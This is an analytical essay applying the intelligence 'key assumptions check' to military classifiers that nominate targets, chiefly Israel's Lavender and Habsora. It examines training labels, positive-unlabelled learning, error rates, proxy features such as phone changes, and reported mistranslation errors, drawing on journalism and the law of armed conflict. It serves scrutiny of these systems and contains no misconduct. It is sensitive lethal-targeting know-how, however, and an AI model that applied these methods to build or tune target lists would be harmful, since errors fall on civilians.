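# Key assumptions checks on classifiers that nominate military targets

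## What is a key assumptions check, and what does a target-nominating classifier assume?

Some armed forces use software called target-nominating classifiers to help them find people and places to attack. The software scores each candidate on how closely it resembles targets that analysts already know about. It then nominates the high scorers, which means putting them forward as possible targets before anyone approves a strike.

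Four systems come up often in public discussion. The Israeli military has Lavender, which deals with people, and Habsora (Hebrew for "the gospel"), which deals with buildings and other physical objects. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency, scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan on how closely they resembled al-Qaeda couriers. It became public in 2015 through documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map and marks possible targets.

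A classifier that nominates targets depends on choices that other people make before an officer approves a strike. They decide whom the training examples count as a combatant, which behaviour is treated as a sign of membership in an armed group, how high a score has to be, and how many mistakes the army will tolerate. People who defend such systems usually point to the officer's approval, but each of these earlier choices is an assumption, and intelligence services have a standard way of examining assumptions, called a key assumptions check.

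### Writing the premises down

In a key assumptions check, a group lists every premise behind a judgment and asks why anyone should believe each one and when it would fail. The check is one of the most common structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that make analysts lay out reasoning they would otherwise keep in their heads. The CIA's 2009 *A Tradecraft Primer* collects such techniques for working analysts. The CIA recommends them because analysts work from incomplete and ambiguous information about adversaries who conceal their intentions, and because the human mind has limits.

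The US Army Training and Doctrine Command's *Red Team Handbook* divides a key assumptions check into four steps. Suppose analysts have concluded that a certain man commands a rocket unit. First, they write down that conclusion for everyone to see. Second, they list every premise it needs, including unstated ones. Here, the premises include that the phone under surveillance is his, that only he carries it, that the informant who named him had no grudge, and that he still holds the post. Third, they challenge each premise. Fourth, they remove any premise the conclusion doesn't need. If they had listed that the man is about forty, they would remove it, because he could command the unit at thirty.

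The assumptions left on the list are the key ones, meaning those that must be true for the conclusion to stand. An assumption can be interesting, doubtful or even false without being key.

In the fourth step, the group numbers the remaining assumptions and draws a line between any two if one influences the other or depends on it being true. The group then questions the assumption with the most lines first.

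TRADOC supplies a set of questions for challenging an assumption, including how much confidence the group has in it, what explains that confidence, and what circumstances might undermine it. Two others matter more for targeting. One is whether the assumption could have been true in the past but false now. Phones change hands and men leave armed groups, so a premise about the rocket commander that was sound in March may be wrong by June. The other is how much the conclusion changes if the assumption proves wrong. If the phone was never the commander's, there is no case against him.

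Some versions of the exercise also grade the assumptions. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, a short online guide that draws on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, has a group that includes outsiders sort them into supported, uncertain and unsupported. The premise that only the man carries the phone would be supported if a surveillance team had watched him make the calls over several weeks, and uncertain if they had seen him with it once. It would be unsupported if nobody in the group could say where the belief came from, even if everyone had held it for a long time.

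The UK Ministry of Defence teaches a shorter version. Its *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, 2021) tells analysts to ask only how valid each assumption is and what follows if it is invalid. It also advises them to search the text for phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown", which tend to rest on unstated assumptions. The ministry offers the check as a remedy for misapplying past experience to a new situation. Elsewhere, the handbook gives an example of a past plan that misled commanders. In 1940 the British and French commands expected Germany to repeat the northern sweep through Belgium of the First World War. They deployed for it despite signs that the attack, which came through the Ardennes, would take another form.

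Either version can be done by a red team, a group from outside the team that produced the judgment, plan or system. In the ministry's definition, given in WiredGov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), red teaming is the "independent application" of thinking techniques to help an end user make better decisions. The end user is normally the commander or agency that owns the plan, so a red team in this sense can advise but has no power to stop anything.

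A classifier applies past experience to new cases, which makes it a natural subject for a key assumptions check, but its assumptions are not written out in words. The software represents "People who change phones often typically belong to the armed wing" as a column of numbers with a weight attached, so a reader cannot find the assumption by looking for the word "typically." Finding it requires knowing how people build classifiers.

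### From known examples to a nomination

To build a classifier, analysts first assemble records of people whose roles they believe they know, and attach a training label to each record. The label is the answer the software should learn to give, such as "member of the armed wing". Often the analysts have only a few confirmed members and many people nobody has investigated. One method for handling this shortage, positive-unlabelled learning, trains on the few confirmed members and presumes that most of the uninvestigated people are not members.

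The data don't directly show who is a member, so developers choose features, which are measurable facts about each person, such as how often he changes phones, whom he calls, and where he sleeps. A feature that stands in for something nobody can measure directly is a proxy feature. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weight of each feature until people labeled "member" score high and the rest score low.

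Once the weights are fixed, the software can score people who have no label. The score measures how closely a person resembles the examples. It does not establish that the person fights for anyone, and it need not be a probability. Among people who score 80 out of 100, the share who are members might be 80 percent or 15 percent, and finding the true share requires a separate check against reliable information.

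Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a ranking of everyone in a territory into a list of targets. The system then nominates the people who score above it. "Colonel Yoav", then commander of the AI centre at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, gave one of the few public descriptions of this step by a serving officer in a talk at Tel Aviv University's AI week. The Guardian reported in April 2024 that he had described ranking people and then setting a threshold. According to Ynetnews, he said that the tool finds "dangerous individuals" in a pool of people and does in seconds what used to take hundreds of hours. He said that in the 2021 war in Gaza the system had picked out leaders of Hamas rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". Ynetnews also reported him saying that Israeli intelligence had used the technology to identify 200 targets during that operation.

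Human review follows the nomination. The Israel Defense Forces described their review process in a June 2024 statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated on October 19, 2026. According to the IDF (2024), a trained intelligence analyst must examine any suggestion from the software and decide whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's decision. An operational commander, who is never the officer who identified the target, decides whether to strike and must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike separately.

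That is a real chain of checks, at least on paper, and it makes a classifier that nominates targets different from one that fires a weapon. But the earlier choices still matter. The IDF says that an analyst using Habsora examines a suggestion in light of the sources behind it and brings in additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Under that wording, the same intercepted call could both prompt a nomination and confirm it. Reviewers also see only what the system nominates. They can reject a bad nomination, but they cannot tell from a series of plausible files that the training examples behind them were badly chosen.

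### Counting the mistakes

People often confuse three measures of how frequently such a system goes wrong. In a hypothetical territory of 100,000 people, 2,000 are lawful targets and a classifier nominates 2,480 people.

| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,480 | 97,520 | 100,000 |

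The base rate is the share of the scored population who are lawful targets, here 2,000 of 100,000, or 2 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people who are not lawful targets but whom the system nominates anyway, here 980 of 98,000, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of nominations that are correct, here 1,500 of 2,480, or about 60 percent.

So an official could truthfully say that this system wrongly flags only one person in a hundred, even though about two in five of the people on its list should not be there. Both figures come from the same row of the table, but they are calculated by dividing by different totals.

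The confusion has serious consequences when someone quotes an "error rate" without saying which one. If 10 percent is the share of nominations that are wrong, precision is 90 percent, and the system above would list about 167 other people if it still found its 1,500 lawful targets. If 10 percent is the false positive rate, it would list 9,800 other people.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the software stays the same. Suppose only 200 of the 100,000 were lawful targets, and the system still found three-quarters of them and wrongly nominated 1 percent of everyone else. It would nominate 150 people correctly and 998 wrongly, a precision of about 13 percent. The pool in Colonel Yoav's example therefore matters. Picking rocket commanders out of a pool of known militants is probably much easier than picking militants out of a whole population, and the people the system misclassifies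 are ones analysts already took for militants. Two hundred targets from the first task are very weak evidence of how well the same method would do on the second.

Nobody running a real system has this table. To fill in the top row, somebody must know who the lawful targets are, and if the army knew that, it would not need the classifier. Analysts can compare a sample of nominations with their best information, but that information often comes from the same kind of judgment that produced the training labels. The column of people the system passed over is harder to fill in, because hardly anyone has a reason to investigate them.

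### What kind of thing Lavender is

Whether all this applies to Lavender is disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used Lavender during the war in Gaza. They said the system rated residents of Gaza by how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked those with high ratings as potential targets.

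The IDF describe Lavender more modestly, as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that an analyst may not treat a person's presence in it as sufficient proof that he is a lawful target. They say Habsora combines data from separate sources and suggests that the analyst look at certain objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". By this account, neither tool selects targets or can be the only basis for selecting one. The IDF also say that both tools reduce the risk of errors, but they give no figures.

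The two accounts contradict each other less than they first appear to. The IDF reject as "completely false" the claims that the tools autonomously select targets and that their use breaks international law. They do not say whether Lavender attaches a score to a person. "Database" would be an odd word for a machine that mainly produces ratings, so the description does count against what the officers said. But a database can hold scores, and the rule that nobody may rely on it alone covers how analysts use an entry, not how it was produced. If the officers are right about practice and the IDF are right about the rule, then either people broke the rule or a brief look at a file was enough to satisfy it.

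Colonel Yoav, a serving officer, said on record that Unit 8200 had software for ranking people and had used it in the field by 2021, which makes the former users' description of the technology a little easier to believe. The tool he described cannot have been Habsora if the IDF are right that Habsora deals with objects. But Ynetnews did not name the tool, and a ranking tool in 2021 does not prove that Lavender was one in 2023. The IDF are defending their own conduct, and the officers spoke anonymously. On whether Lavender scores people, the officers' account seems more likely because it is more specific than the IDF's and fits what the colonel said.

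Much of the check still applies even if the IDF's description is entirely accurate, because someone still decides what gets a person into the database, which links between records are worth showing to an analyst, and how strong a building's "potential" must be before Habsora suggests it.

### Four premises for the list

Applied to a target-nominating classifier, the second step of the technique yields many premises, from the accuracy of phone records to the spelling of names. Four of them are key in TRADOC's sense, because the case for acting on a nomination falls if any one of them is false:

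1. The people with the "member" label are lawful targets, and the people without it mostly are not.
2. The proxy features separate lawful targets from everyone else, among the people whom the system now scores as well as among the examples.
3. The threshold sits where it keeps wrong nominations within the number that the army tolerates.
4. That number is acceptable.

The data cannot supply any of these assumptions, including the labels. The IDF define the people they may attack as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or people who directly participate in hostilities. A phone record does not show whether a driver on the group's payroll fits that definition. An analyst decides how to label him, and the software then copies that decision many thousands of times. The IDF acknowledge this, perhaps unintentionally, when they explain that their tools work from sources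 that analysts have already assessed and categorised.

The data are more useful for checking proxies, since an algorithm can accurately detect that the known members changed phones often. But if the examples include no displaced civilians, it can't detect whether they also change phones often. Somebody has to judge whether the examples resemble the population, and keep reassessing this as the population changes.

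The fourth premise, the choice of threshold, is a legal and moral judgment, although it looks like the most technical of the four. In the imaginary territory, a lower threshold would catch some of the 500 lawful targets whom the system missed, but it would also add to the 980 people whom it wrongly nominated. A statistician can calculate this trade-off for every possible threshold, as far as the labels are sound. To choose one, however, someone must decide how many people the army may wrongly nominate in order to find one more fighter.

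TRADOC's method of choosing where to start by counting links produces a tie between the labels and the threshold. The labels connect to all three other premises, because developers choose and weight the proxies by how well they match the labels, and assume the labels are true when they set the threshold or measure an error rate. The threshold also has three links, since it depends on the labels, the proxies and the tolerated error. TRADOC suggests settling ties by anonymous vote, but the direction of the links, which the counting method ignores, seems a better guide. It favors starting with the labels, because the other three premises depend on them. A red team that finds a badly placed threshold can ask for a new one the same afternoon. If it finds that the labels are wrong, it also loses the figures it would have used to judge everything else, because the system was tested against those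 labels.

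## Whom do the training labels count as a combatant?

An analyst who labels a man "member" is judging both what he does for the armed group and whether the law lets an army attack someone who does that. The analyst may have doubts about both judgments but cannot record them in the label.

The learning algorithm has no access to the analyst's reasons either. It finds what the labelled people have in common and gives high scores to anyone who shares it. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, an article on military AI, gives an example from air defence. If enough of the objects labelled "incoming threat" in the training data were flying towards a base at more than 300 knots, the system will probably mark other objects that do the same as threats, and these will sometimes include airliners. Nobody wrote that rule, and the people who chose the labels may not know it exists.

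### Civil defence workers in the training data

Most of what the public knows about Lavender's labels comes from one person. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a source who had worked with the military data science team that trained the system said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants.

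He also argued that, even if someone thinks those employees deserve to die, training on how they communicate makes the system more likely to select other civilians by mistake, because it now looks for people with "a civilian communication profile".

Suppose that 40 of 200 people labelled "member" are rescue workers. After every air strike they receive a burst of calls from strangers, ring ambulance drivers and travel to the site. Few people in the general population do this, so a burst of calls after a strike helps to distinguish the labelled people from everyone else, and the algorithm gives it weight. The scores of ambulance drivers, hospital porters and journalists then rise too, even though no analyst labelled them, so the 40 doubtful labels could produce hundreds of doubtful nominations.

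The testimony is specific, but it comes from an anonymous source describing files that outsiders have not seen. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cautions that the reporting is hard to verify and that outsiders do not know exactly what data Lavender uses. Other sources in the same investigation gave the testimony some support, saying that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers by mistake. A senior officer, B., said that at times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

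Training the system on such people would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Police officers in a territory that Hamas governs probably phone Hamas members anyway, so they might score high even if the training data included no police officers. B. was also explaining what happens when the army lowers the threshold, and may not have been talking about the labels. The source's account of the training data is plausible but still has almost no corroboration.

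Human Rights Watch (2024) also worries that the labels might follow definitions as broad as those the Israeli military has applied in the West Bank, where it has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups or identifying with them. If they did, the nominations would follow those definitions too. Human Rights Watch presents this as a risk and has no evidence that it happened.

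### How the law would label four people

The treaties that govern wars between a state and an armed group use the terms "civilian" and "organized armed group" without defining them. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance to fill this gap. Under that guidance, a person belongs to an armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts that amount to direct participation in hostilities.

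An act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. It must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. A recruit whom an armed group has trained and equipped to fight counts as a member even before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not count as members unless they also fight. People who make or smuggle weapons outside a specific military operation do not count either. They all remain civilians, whom an army may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

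The US Department of Defense defines membership in an armed group more broadly in its *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015. As Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* explains, the department counts as members people who do work similar to combat support or combat service support in a state's army. It also lists signs of membership, such as using a safe house closed to outsiders or travelling with the group to remote places. Someone who substantially supports the group's operations may be "constructively" part of it without having joined.

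A serious argument for the wider test is that a state's enemies may attack its trained soldiers at any time, including those who work in logistics, while the ICRC's test would not let the state treat the other side's bomb-makers the same way. Just Security accepts this argument but argues that the department overcorrects. Several of the signs come from American court cases about whether the government could detain men at Guantánamo Bay, and the power to detain is often broader than the power to kill. The department also doesn't warn that some armed groups have political or social wings whose staff are civilians. Neither the ICRC nor the United States is a neutral court. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017), which compares the two tests, describes the ICRC as a private organisation and the United States as a country that had been fighting continuously for over fifteen years.

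The table applies both tests, and the loose usage that the +972 source described, to four imaginary people. The entries are interpretations of the tests, not rulings.

| Person | ICRC test | US test | "Hamas operative", used loosely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic policeman employed by a Hamas-run ministry | Not a member | Unclear | Member |
| Man who builds explosives for the armed wing, for no particular attack | Not a member | Member | Member |
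| Fighter who left two years ago and runs a shop | Not a member | Possibly still a member | Depends on the age of his file |
| Neighbour who brings fighters food, unpaid | Not a member | Possibly a member | Unclear |

Under the ICRC's test, a policeman would be a member of an armed group if he regularly fought as part of his job, but not because of the job alone. The ICRC likewise treats state police as soldiers when the state incorporates their armed units into its army, or when they in fact do an army's work.

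The shopkeeper's label depends on whether he has to prove that he has left the group. The ICRC compares men like him to reservists, who are civilians until the group calls them back. The US department expects a former member to show "clearly and affirmatively" that he has left, for example by joining a reconciliation programme and swearing loyalty to the government. Just Security points out that this may be wholly impractical for a man who still lives under the group's control.

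One of +972's sources raised a case similar to the neighbour's. He asked whether someone who takes no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things" is an operative, and called the boundary vague.

All three definitions would count a man who fires rockets every week as a combatant. The IDF's definition refers to Hamas's military wing, so it seems to exclude the traffic policeman, but it doesn't make clear whether the bomb-maker or the shopkeeper counts. An older Israeli ruling, a 2006 High Court judgment quoted by the ICRC, is closer to the ICRC's test. The court held that a civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home", and who commits a chain of hostile acts as part of his role there, loses his immunity even during the short rests between those acts. A bomb-maker might fit that description, but a man who only brings food would not.

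The ICRC also holds that, when in doubt, an army must presume a person is protected. An analyst applying that rule to training labels would leave off the "member" label whenever they were unsure.

A loose definition also makes the system look more accurate than it is, because the people who check the nominations are likely to use the same definition. In the imaginary territory, 980 of the 2,480 nominations were wrong, so precision was about 60 percent. If 600 of those 980 were policemen and the reviewers counted policemen as members, they would report a precision of about 85 percent. +972's sources said that intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's output for each person's "affiliation with Hamas". A traffic policeman on the ministry's payroll might well pass that check.

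### Learning from the members somebody found

Even a perfect definition would leave the army with few labels. B. told +972 that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and did not know who they were. An army also does not keep a list of confirmed civilians. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same difficulty in biology, where an expert asked for examples of proteins that do not belong in a specialised database can only answer "all other proteins".

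Positive-unlabelled learning is one way to work with such data. According to Human Rights Watch, Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a tool of this type in a February 2023 presentation, apparently the talk by Colonel Yoav mentioned earlier. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an example may lack a label either because it is truly negative or because it is a positive that nobody selected for labelling. Developers cannot tell these cases apart from the data alone, so they have to make an assumption about how the known members were identified.

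Elkan and Noto assume that they are a random sample of all members. Write x for a person's features, y = 1 if he is a member, and s = 1 if analysts have labelled him as one. Let c be the share of all members whom analysts have labelled. An ordinary classifier trained to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones estimates p(s = 1 | x), the chance that a person with features x has a label. To have one he must be a member, and analysts must also have found him, so his chance of having a label is his chance of being a member multiplied by c. Dividing by c gives the formula:

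p(y = 1 | x) = p(s = 1 | x) / c

Suppose 2,000 members live in the territory and analysts know 200 of them, so c is 0.1. If the classifier gives a man a 6 percent chance of having a label, his chance of being a member is 6 percent divided by 0.1, or 60 percent. Dividing everyone's figure by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so an army that wants only a ranking doesn't need to know c.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. In one demonstration, Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, labelled a fraction c = 0.2 of the positives, and estimated c as 0.1928.

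One assumption is that everyone labeled "member" is one, which would be false of Lavender if the +972 source is right. Another concerns the value of c. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that c cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions, because few labels could mean few members or poor detection. The 200 known members might be a tenth of 2,000 or half of 400. In the second case, the man with the 6 percent figure has a 12 percent chance of being a member. One could estimate c by assuming that members and non-members never have the same features, but that is hard to believe of fighters who live among civilians and use the same phone network.

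Random selection is the least realistic assumption. Bekker and colleagues note that known positives are often those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Armies find members by intercepting calls, questioning prisoners and paying informants, so they mostly find members who talk on phones or whom informants know. A separate detection rate for each type of person then has to replace the single number c.

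This distorts the ranking as well as the probabilities. If a man who avoids phones has a 50 percent chance of being a member, but analysts find only 1 in 100 members like him, the classifier gives him a score of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. If another man phones constantly and has only a 10 percent chance, but analysts find 1 in 5 members like him, his score is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The second man ranks well above the first, even though he is very probably a civilian.

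One correction, by Bekker and colleagues, weights each known positive by how hard he was to find. If analysts find one in ten members of his type, he stands for ten people, nine of them still unlabelled. The detection rates must be known or estimated, and estimating them requires a further assumption, such as that detection depends on only a few of the features. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, report that existing corrections of this kind deteriorate drastically when their assumptions fail. In their own method, labellers attach a confidence to each known positive, and the confidences need not be accurate probabilities as long as they rank people correctly. An army could try this, but analysts who feel surest about the men they overhear most often might get the ranking wrong.

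Analysts can also test for the problem. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) describes a test that starts from an estimate of how many positives exist. The test adds the highest-scoring unlabelled people to the known positives until the group reaches that number, and treats the result as the full set of positives. It then assigns artificial labels at random within the set, many times, and measures how far each randomly labelled group differs from the whole set. If the real labelled group differs much more than the random ones do, analysts did not find its members at random.

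Teisseyre and colleagues think a false pass may be worse than a false alarm, because it sends developers back to the simple method where it may fail. A false pass is a real danger in targeting because the test fills its set with unlabelled people who resemble the known members, so a fighter who leaves no phone trail may never enter it. A pass would therefore be only weak evidence that the labels are unbiased, though a failure would be good evidence of bias.

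This technique has a short, correct proof, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh on it in concluding that its use on a large population relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But the proof applies only to members found at random, and it is hard to see how any army could find them that way.

### Wrong labels and old ones

Some labels are mistakes. +972's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Similar mistakes could enter the training data. If they are scattered at random, they mostly add noise, because a baker and a teacher mislabelled by accident have little in common that the algorithm could learn. Mislabelling a whole profession does more harm, because its members share habits that the algorithm can learn to associate with combatants. An error count that treats both kinds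 alike is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

Other labels were correct when assigned but became wrong when the person stopped fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, a fighter who gives up his combat function regains full protection from attack, though he can still be prosecuted. His label remains unless someone removes it or has given it an end date. The IDF say that Lavender's database is "regularly updated and its data verified", which would help if the updates remove people who have left. But correcting a man's entry does not change a classifier already trained on it. The developers have to retrain the classifier, and the IDF do not say whether or when this happens. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by a British defence think tank, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it is in use.

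### Nominations that return as labels

A label can also come from the classifier itself. Suppose the system nominates a man because he resembles known members, an analyst approves the nomination after a brief look, and the strike report lists him as a dead militant. If the developers add him to the training data, the next version will be trained on that label. Andersin notes that labelling by likeness yields only a probability, but the training data would record the man as a confirmed militant.

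Police forces have had the same problem. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that sends officers to areas with more recorded crime and then updates itself with the crime those officers discover. They proved that in their model this loop can run away, so that the software no longer learns the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents slowed the loop but could not stop it. Changing the software's input data stopped it without changing the software itself.

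The military version could be harder to correct. Residents report burglaries whether or not police are nearby, but few people would tell an army that it has missed a fighter or that a dead man was a civilian. There is no public evidence that Lavender learns from its own nominations. Developers could rule this out by recording the origin of every label and excluding any that began as a nomination, unless separate evidence, such as a captured membership list, confirmed it.

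### What the analysts' categories were for

The IDF responds to most of this by saying that its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". If the labels come from the army's formal procedure for identifying targets, they rest on trained judgment and several kinds of source, which is a better basis than most commercial training data have. The IDF can also argue that a loose label need not lead to anyone's death, because human review follows a nomination. But +972's sources say that in the first weeks of the war this review often consisted only of checking that the target was a man.

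The weak point in the IDF's answer is the word "categorized", because analysts categorise people for many reasons. An analyst who maps the staff of the Internal Security Ministry to understand how Hamas governs may correctly file a clerk under "Hamas" without deciding that the army may kill him. If a developer later uses that file as a training label, the clerk becomes an example of a combatant although nobody judged him to be one. The IDF say Lavender is not a list of confirmed targets, so the database probably covers more people than the law allows them to attack. The IDF do not say whether its entries were ever used as training labels.

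The army presumably holds records that could settle much of this. The labellers' written instructions would show which definition they used. A count of the "member" labels by employer would confirm or refute the +972 source's claim about the ministry and the civil defence workers. Lawyers and analysts from outside the unit could relabel a random sample of the files, without seeing the original labels, once under the ICRC's test and once under the American one. If they agreed with nearly all of the original labels even under the narrower test, the IDF's defence would be strong.

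The developers could also remove the disputed labels, retrain the classifier and compare its nominations with the original ones. If almost the same people appeared on both lists, including civil defence workers in the training data would have made little difference to the nominations, whether or not it was justified.

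## What do communication patterns and associations show about a person?

Even with perfect labels, a classifier would have to recognise fighters by traits that surveillance can record, such as whom they phone and how often they move house. How strongly one of these proxy features indicates membership of the armed group depends on how much more common it is among members than among everyone else.

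### How much a trait is worth

Statisticians express that comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (share of members with the trait) ÷ (share of everyone else with the trait)

In a hypothetical territory of 100,000 people, 3 percent are members. If 40 percent of members and 4 percent of everyone else change phones every few months, the trait describes 1,200 members and 3,880 civilians. Only about 24 percent of the people who have it are members, even though its likelihood ratio of ten sounds like strong evidence.

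Working in odds gives the same answer faster. Before anyone looks at his phone, the odds that a man is a member are 3 to 97. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives 30 to 97, or 24 percent. That is eight times the starting probability, which would justify a closer look at him. For membership to be more likely than not, the trait would have to be over 32 times as common among members as among others. For a probability of 90 percent, it would have to be 291 times as common.

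When judging whether a communication pattern marks someone as a fighter, people tend to forget to consider how common the pattern is among civilians. An officer who has examined the phones of fifty captured fighters may not know whether civilians use theirs the same way. A learning algorithm has an advantage because its data include civilians, but its figures are only reliable for the people and period those data cover.

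### The features reported for Lavender

Lavender's full list of features and their weights are secret. The best-known examples come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who became commander of Unit 8200 that year. +972 Magazine reported that Sariel describes a "target machine" that could use "hundreds and thousands" of features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. In his description, people choose the first features and the machine finds more on its own over time.

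The book doesn't name Lavender. But in December 2024, three people familiar with the Israeli systems told the Washington Post that these factors could raise a person's Lavender score, as could being named in Hamas files. In February 2025, an intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the ranking also drew on intercepted calls and family ties, such as having a father who was a known militant and had served time. The Post's list is similar enough to Sariel's that the newspaper's sources may have been partly remembering the book, but they were describing Lavender itself, so the features are probably real.

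Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant is weak evidence because militants also share groups with relatives, neighbours and other parents at their children's schools. Suppose that analysts know 200 militants in the invented territory, and that each belongs to five groups of 50 people. Those groups have 49,000 places for other people. Many places would go to the same people, but even if this overlap cut the number by two-thirds, about 16,000 people would share a group with a known militant, over five times the militant organisation's total membership. Journalists join such groups for work, and SKYNET gave one journalist a high score. A group of six men, four of them known militants, would be much better evidence than a neighbourhood group of 200 about water deliveries. A feature that records only "shares a group" therefore leaves out most of the useful information.

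Militants and smugglers change phones to avoid surveillance, and people who buy cheap second-hand phones replace them often. In a war, almost everybody has a reason to change phones. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of +972's sources said, explaining that people lose them or give them to a friend or a wife.

Changing addresses is the clearest case of a trait whose meaning the war changed, because the Israeli army itself told people to move. On October 13, 2023, it ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to go south within 24 hours (Human Rights Watch). About a week later, according to +972, the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. By July 2025, the war had damaged or destroyed about 78 percent of the buildings in Gaza, according to UN satellite analysis cited in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*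 (Ben Daniel, 2026).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 percent of a population are members. Before a war, 30 percent of members and 3 percent of everyone else move house twice in a year, a likelihood ratio of ten. During the war, 90 percent of members and 75 percent of everyone else do, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Someone who has moved twice now has a less than 4 percent chance of being a member, barely above the base rate. A classifier with its pre-war weights would still score that person as if the chance were 24 percent. The developers may have prevented this by counting only moves before October 2023 or by retraining on wartime data.

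Being named in Hamas files would sometimes be the strongest of the four features. A payroll of the armed wing, for example, is close to direct evidence. But Hamas also governed Gaza, and a government's files name teachers, patients, building permit applicants and people the police suspected of something. The Post does not say which files counted. Unless the feature separates a brigade's roster from a ministry's correspondence, its likelihood ratio is an average of a very high value for the roster and a value close to one for the correspondence.

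These features can fail in different ways, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another.

| What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The trait does not indicate membership | A teacher shares a neighbourhood chat group with a militant | Measure how common the trait is among ordinary people, then narrow or drop it |
| The trait belongs to a different person | A man buys a phone that a militant used to own | Establish who holds the phone now |
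| The trait's meaning has shifted since training | A family moves four times to escape bombing | Measure the trait again in current data and retrain |

### The wrong person's phone

Gaza had about 2.3 million residents before the war and, by its telecommunications ministry's count, 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions. Many of the people without a subscription were small children, but many phones were probably shared. Human Rights Watch concludes that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a human target, especially in a conflict, when people may change devices in an emergency.

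B., the senior officer who spoke to +972, said that a common error occurred when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". An officer could check that the target was male by listening to the voice, which would reveal that a militant had handed his phone to his wife but not that he had handed it to his son.

Names cause a similar problem. If ten men in a territory share the name and nickname on a captured roster, and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a one in ten chance of being the man on it. If all ten are nominated, nine of the nominations will be wrong even if the roster is accurate. Home ownership can be misleading too. A soldier who had worked with the targeting systems told the Associated Press that AI might flag a house whose owner has links to Hamas but lives elsewhere, so people must confirm who is inside before a strike.

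*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that intelligence officers interviewed in the documentary *NAZA* said hearing the phrase "daddy's home" on a child's phone would be enough to trigger an air strike. This inference is used to find a man whom the army has already decided to attack, but it rests on the same kind of premise, and the chain is even longer: the phone must belong to his child, the speaker must be that child, and "daddy" must be him. Where several displaced families share a flat, the speaker could easily be somebody else's child. The film is weaker corroboration of the +972 investigation than it may seem, because Yuval Abraham wrote the investigation and co-directed the film.

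### A mistranslation and a list of students

Before software can count suspicious words or names, it often has to translate them. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the machine mistranslated an Arabic word that means "payment" and also describes the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation initially missed the error, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer said he happened to be there and caught it.

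The officer also described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which the system had attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza. He said that it was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he hadn't noticed. Being named in a document can be badly misleading evidence when nobody has established what the document is. A single misread document can also cast suspicion on a thousand people, far more than a misheard phone call usually would.

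The Israeli military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation or intelligence used to identify a target. Both stories come from one anonymous officer, and somebody caught both errors, so the stories do not show how often such errors lead to a strike. But in the payment case, the required review had already happened and had failed, at least at first.

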